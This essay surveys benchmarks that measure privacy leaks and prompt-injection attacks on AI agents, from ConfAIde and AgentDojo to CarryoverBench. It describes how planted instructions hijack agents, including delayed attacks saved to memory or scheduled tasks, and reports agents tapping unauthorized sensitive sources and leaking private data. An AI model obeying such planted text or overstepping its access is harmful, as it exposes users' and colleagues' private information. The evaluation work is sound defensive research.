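Suppose the manager's agent puts Dana's redundancy terms in the team calendar and replies that it has added the note. The reply shows no sign of a leak. The tool call contains the terms and the calendar's name, but a tester who reads it still has to find out who can open that calendar. If the tester logs in with Dana's permissions instead, they can see the note directly.

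A test that ended when the agent replied would have missed the delayed ReLeak attack through saved files, even if someone had been watching the right server.

The first well-known test sets for this kind of privacy tested only the text that models produce. *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim et al., 2023) introduced ConfAIde, which has four levels of difficulty. At the hardest level, the model reads the transcript of a meeting where people discuss a colleague's secret before the colleague joins. They also mention something everyone needs to know, such as a deadline. The model has to write a summary for everyone, including the colleague, that contains that information but leaves out the secret. In these tasks, which used only 20 transcripts, GPT-4 revealed private information to the wrong people 39% of the time and ChatGPT 57%, despite instructions to preserve privacy.

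*PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) measures leaks in the agent's tool call. Its 493 cases are built from the five parameters of contextual integrity. In each case, the model receives a record of what an agent has already read and done, then writes the final action, such as an email to the user's manager. A second model judges whether the recipient could infer the private fact from that action. Even with privacy instructions, GPT-4 leaked in 25.68% of cases and Llama-3-70B in 38.69%. The researchers chose cases likely to cause leaks, so these rates don't represent everyday use.

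In PrivacyLens, the user's request specifies the recipient, so the test can detect when an agent tells that person too much, but not when it writes to the right person in a place where others can read the message.

### Asking a model and watching it act

Shao and colleagues also asked each model directly whether the disclosure would be acceptable. Models did well on these questions but still leaked the information when they had to write the email. This is a strong reason to test models' actions. Researchers often cite another comparison for the same purpose, but it is weaker evidence than it seems.

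*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested web agents on 246 tasks using working copies of a shopping site, a Reddit-style forum and the code-hosting system GitLab. Each agent also received a chat, email or note containing the information it needed for the task and private details it didn't need. One agent, asked to approve a colleague's code, mentioned in its public comment that somebody would soon be away.

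The researchers report that models look far safer when asked about privacy than when observed acting. However, the scores they give for acting appear to be task-completion scores copied by mistake. The privacy scores from their main results give a more mixed comparison. GPT-4o avoided a leak in 63.8% of tasks but scored 91.5% when only asked about privacy. GPT-4 Turbo scored almost the same on both, at 74.8% in action and 76.8% when asked. Llama-3.3-70B did better in action, at 88.2% against 81.7%. Asking models about privacy is an unreliable substitute for testing them, since it can overstate or understate how well they avoid leaks.

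AgentDAM is especially relevant because many of its tasks consist of ordinary write actions. The table shows the number of tasks in which at least one tested model leaked data, before and after the researchers added privacy instructions with worked examples.

| Action | Leaked before | Leaked after |
|---|---|---|
| Forum post | 89 of 96 | 18 of 96 |
| GitLab issue | 14 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| GitLab comment | 10 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
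| Shop contact form | 22 of 42 | 16 of 42 |

The instructions helped a lot with forum posts but not at all with GitLab comments. This difference would not show up in an overall score because forum posts make up a large share of the tasks.

AgentDAM scores an agent's tool calls by having a judge model read the text of every action. It doesn't check who can open the page afterwards, and it would tend to miss leaks made through clicks alone, like those in *AgentTell*.

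AgentDAM gives agents all the private material they might misuse at the start, while *GapLeak* (2026) examines agents that search for more. When a task lacked some information, agents turned to sensitive sources they were not authorized to use, and misleading guidance on a website then led them to disclose what they had collected. Telling agents to use only what they needed reduced these disclosures but did not eliminate them, and the agents completed fewer tasks.

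### Checking the simulated workspace

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was the main test for several of the fixed-rule systems. It simulates a workspace with an inbox, a calendar, a file store and other services, and hides attackers' instructions in some of the contents. After each run, ordinary code checks what changed in the workspace to determine whether the attacker's goal was met, for example whether the agent sent a security code to the attacker's address.

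This test counts an email only if the agent sent it, so it comes closer to what an outsider would see than reading a proposed tool call does. The researchers avoided using a judge model because a planted instruction that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

The first version paired users' tasks with attackers' goals in 629 ways, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900. But each security check tests only whether the attacker's goal was achieved, so it isn't designed to detect an agent sharing a salary with the wrong colleague on its own initiative.

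AgentDojo's tasks are also becoming dated. *StepGuard* (2026) uses them alongside a newer test set, AgentDyn, whose tasks take longer and include work on GitHub. AgentDyn's tasks also contain helpful instructions from third parties, so a defence can't do well just by ignoring every instruction it finds in a document.

### Messages between agents

When several agents share a job, data can leak before any of them writes to the user. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that sent a patient's complete medical record to another agent before writing an appointment confirmation that leaked nothing.

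Their benchmark has 1,000 scenarios, and the main results cover final answers, messages between agents, and shared memory. In systems with several agents, 27.2% of runs leaked something in the final answer, and 68.9% leaked in at least one of the three places. Checking only final answers therefore misses about 61% of the runs that leaked. The researchers write that it misses 41.7% of violations, but that figure is the difference between the two rates, so it is a share of all runs.

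Not all of these runs exposed data to an outsider. El Yagoubi and colleagues count any unnecessary sharing, even between two agents in the same company. That standard is reasonable for medical records, and internal messages often end up in logs that more people can read. But the 68.9% measures how widely data spread inside the system, and is weak evidence of how often the wrong person could see it.

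### Choosing a public or private message

*SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests the choice of audience more directly, using 160 workplace scenarios for groups of three to five agents. Each agent knows some facts it may tell everyone, some it may share only in a private message, and some it must keep secret. In one scenario, a personnel agent has to plan redundancies with a manager and a finance agent without revealing that a particular employee is on protected leave.

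The simulator delivers a private message only to its named recipients. A judge model then scores the conversation using a note of who could see each message.

The researchers compared a basic prompt with three others. One made the agent check its message for secrets before sending it. The "coach" prompt added a fresh analysis of the other agents before every turn, and the "beliefs" prompt kept a running record of their knowledge and goals. The table gives the rate of serious privacy violations.

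| Model | Basic | Check for secrets | Coach | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2% | 8.8% | 1.9% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5 | 8.1% | 3.8% | 5.5% | 7.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24.3% | 17.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.5% | 5.1% | 0.7% | 1.5% |

Keeping track of other agents seems to help some models a great deal. To check whether GPT-4o had merely benefited from taking notes, the researchers had it keep an equally long record of its own plans. Its violation rate was 7.1% with that record and 2.7% with the one about other agents. But GPT-5 gained almost nothing from tracking other agents and did better with the simpler check for secrets.

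A low violation rate can also come from poor communication. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes addressed messages to recipients who didn't exist, so those messages couldn't leak anything. YS and colleagues therefore combine privacy in one score with how well agents share permitted facts, ask for missing ones and avoid delay. GPT-5 with the coach scored highest, at 0.62 out of 1. Agents were weakest at asking for information, and in about 80% of the failures the agent never asked.

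SOTOPIA-TOM still simplifies the problem, because its agents know which facts are sensitive and a public message goes to everyone in the group and nobody else. An office agent often knows neither which facts are sensitive nor who will see what it writes.

### Agents in lasting groups

Most tests give an agent one short task. *Got a Secret?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa, 2026) placed 2,533 agents on a simulated social network for 25 days. Each agent had a private profile of an invented person, with about 97 details covering health, money, work and other subjects. The agents ran on three GPT-5 models and could read, post, reply and vote in 124 communities. Everyone on the network could read what the agents wrote, so outsiders could see the same text that each agent produced.

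About 1.8% of the 111,209 posts and replies revealed something private. The rate was 12.8% for replies that followed a leaking message and 1.6% for those that followed a clean one. The researchers call this social contagion. Contagion may explain part of the difference, but leak rates also varied by community, from under 2% to over 16%. A thread where agents introduce themselves will contain many disclosures in a row even if no agent influences another.

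A second experiment provides better evidence because the researchers deliberately varied the agents' surroundings. They froze the network, added different numbers of posts that casually disclosed private details, and let one agent at a time act on it. They did this 7,000 times with seven models. Telling the agents to keep private information private reduced GPT-5's leaking posts and replies from 2,296 to 482, but GPT-4o's only from 2,624 to 2,102.

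The paper's headline comparison is less reliable. The reported violation rate for OpenAI's models rose from 19.95% in isolated prompts to 45.30% in the social setting, but the first figure comes from CIMemories, a benchmark with different tasks, so the rise can't be attributed to the group alone. Priyanshu and colleagues also describe their counts as an upper bound, since the judge model only approximates what people would consider inappropriate. For example, giving a first name in a community for introductions may be harmless.

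### Harm in a later session

Many agents keep a memory file and a list of scheduled tasks that persist after a conversation ends. An attacker can get the agent to save an instruction that it will carry out later. In the first session, the agent writes only to its own files, which outsiders can't read, so a test that covers only that session finds no leak.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *After the Attacker Leaves*, built CarryoverBench to measure such attacks. It has 101 attack tasks in 12 settings, such as email, banking and code review. In 35 tasks the harm comes at once, in 30 a scheduled task triggers it, and in 36 it waits in memory until the user makes a related request. The researchers score two stages separately:

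attack success = chance of planting × chance of triggering once planted

With Qwen3-235B, for example, 93.3% of the scheduled attacks were planted and 89.3% of those later ran, which gives a success rate of 83.3%.

To test whether the danger fades, the researchers opened five new sessions after the attacker had left. The table gives shares of all tasks of each kind.

| Model | Scheduled: planted | Scheduled: ran in fifth session | Memory: planted | Memory: ran in fifth session |
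|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.3% | 3.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 22.2% | 16.7% |
| GLM-5 | 40.0% | 33.3% | 25.0% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.0% | 50.0% | 47.2% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.3% | 70.0% | 66.7% | 41.7% |

Most planted instructions still worked in the fifth session. The researchers told three of the models that they could inspect their saved files and delete anything suspicious, but none deleted any entries. This suggests checking what an agent saves when it saves it, because later sessions offered little further protection.

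The memory results probably overstate the everyday risk, because each follow-up request concerned the subject of the planted instruction, while a real user would mostly ask about other things. This objection doesn't apply to the scheduled tasks, which needed no request from the user.

CarryoverBench uses fixed rules to look for the attacker's address in tool calls, so planted instructions can't influence the check. Because the rules can miss leaks to addresses that aren't on their list, Xu and colleagues treat the rates as a way to compare models, not as exact measures of risk.

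### Where each test looks

| Test | What it scores | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| ConfAIde | The model's words | Tool calls |
| PrivacyLens | The final tool call | Readers other than the named recipient |
| AgentDojo | The simulated workspace after the run | Leaks that no attacker asked for |
| AgentDAM | The text of each browser action | Who can open the page, and what clicks reveal |
| AgentLeak | Final answers, messages between agents and shared memory | Leaks through tool calls, logs and files, which its main results leave out |
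| SOTOPIA-TOM | Messages, with a record of who could read each | Readers outside the conversation |
| *Got a Secret?* | Posts that everyone on the network can read | Leaks through private channels |
| CarryoverBench | Tool calls, including those in later sessions | Leaks to addresses its rules don't recognise |
| *Silent Egress* | Requests that reach the attacker's server | Leaks by other routes, such as DNS |

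Only the last of these has a receiver for the data outside the agent's own system. AgentDojo, SOTOPIA-TOM and *Got a Secret?* simulate what an outsider would see, which works as long as the simulation includes every observer. For example, a simulated file store won't follow links in a saved document unless its designers already know that real file stores do.

### Prompt injection results in system cards

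AI companies publish their own results in system cards. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best score yet on a prompt injection benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan. The commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* describes a further improvement against indirect injection in the next release.

The success rate of attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on their route. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), about 0.05% of direct attacks succeeded, but attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often. The security vendor NeuralTrust gives the model's robustness as 1.000 for connectors, which link it to outside services, and 0.910 for function calls, the tool calls that developers define. If these scores are shares of attacks resisted, about 9% of attacks on function calls succeeded.

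These models all predate Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, so their results don't show how the newer models would perform. The scores also don't show which actions the attackers wanted. A model might resist every attempt to make it email a password but still copy private meetings into a shared calendar, and a single score for connectors would combine the two results.

### Dummy data and outsider accounts

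Testers usually plant invented private data so they can recognise it if it turns up in the wrong place. El Yagoubi and colleagues used three kinds: unique markers, realistic fake numbers such as credit card numbers, and ordinary sentences about a person. Searching for the exact markers never raised a false alarm, but it found only 8% of the leaks. Adding patterns for things like card numbers raised this to 18%. Adding a judge model as well raised it to 93.4%, because most leaks were paraphrases.

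Markers are therefore good for proving that a leak happened, but a leak can happen without exposing one. The keyword rewards used to train models to protect privacy have the same weakness. Judge models can detect leaks that these methods miss, but they make some errors, and testers have to keep planted instructions from reaching the judge.

The tester also needs a stand-in for the outsider. *Silent Egress* used a server. For a ticket or shared file, the stand-in would be an account with an outsider's permissions. The security companies' demonstrations, such as PromptArmor's test of Claude Cowork, came closest to using one. Such an account can reveal a sharing setting that the tester didn't know about, but only for the kind of outsider it represents. A stranger's account might have missed the Gemini calendar leak.

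### Harmless tasks, repeated runs and adaptive attackers

A leak test also needs harmless tasks, because an agent that refuses everything never leaks. Debenedetti and colleagues report how many tasks an agent completes without an attack, how many it completes during one, and how often the attacker succeeds. Anthropic's separate error rates for auto mode serve the same purpose. In CarryoverBench, a written warning about saved instructions stopped every delayed attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the model's score for useful work under attack fell from 87.9% to 78.6%. The same warning made Qwen3-235B more vulnerable to attacks through memory, whose success rate rose from 52.8% to 72.2%.

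Models can behave differently each time, so testers repeat their runs. Zharmagambetov and colleagues ran most of their evaluations three times and averaged the results. Ruling out rare leaks takes more runs. If an agent leaks nothing in 30 independent runs, its true leak rate could still be nearly 10%. Small test sets also make results uncertain. GPT-5.4 failed 22.9% of the immediate attacks in CarryoverBench, but with only 35 tasks, the researchers put the plausible range for its failure rate at 10% to 38%.

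Repeating one attack doesn't show whether a defence would stop a modified version. Debenedetti and colleagues warn that it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops any particular attack but fails against others. They designed AgentDojo so that researchers could add attacks aimed at a specific defence, and they sometimes count an attacker as successful if any of several attempts works. The perfect scores in *Silent Egress* are therefore provisional, because its attacks were simple and didn't adapt to each defence.

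### Asking who can see the output

ConfAIde comes closest to asking a model directly who can see something. In one set of 270 short stories, a person tells a friend a secret, and the friend later talks to somebody who might benefit from hearing it. The model must write what the friend should say and list every character who knows the secret. PrivacyLens asks only whether sharing a fact with a given recipient is acceptable. In SOTOPIA-TOM, the "beliefs" prompt makes an agent write down what the others know, but the researchers score its messages, not the accuracy of that record.

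Even in ConfAIde, the model has to identify who already knows a fact, which it can work out from the story. An office agent couldn't work out in the same way who can open the team calendar.
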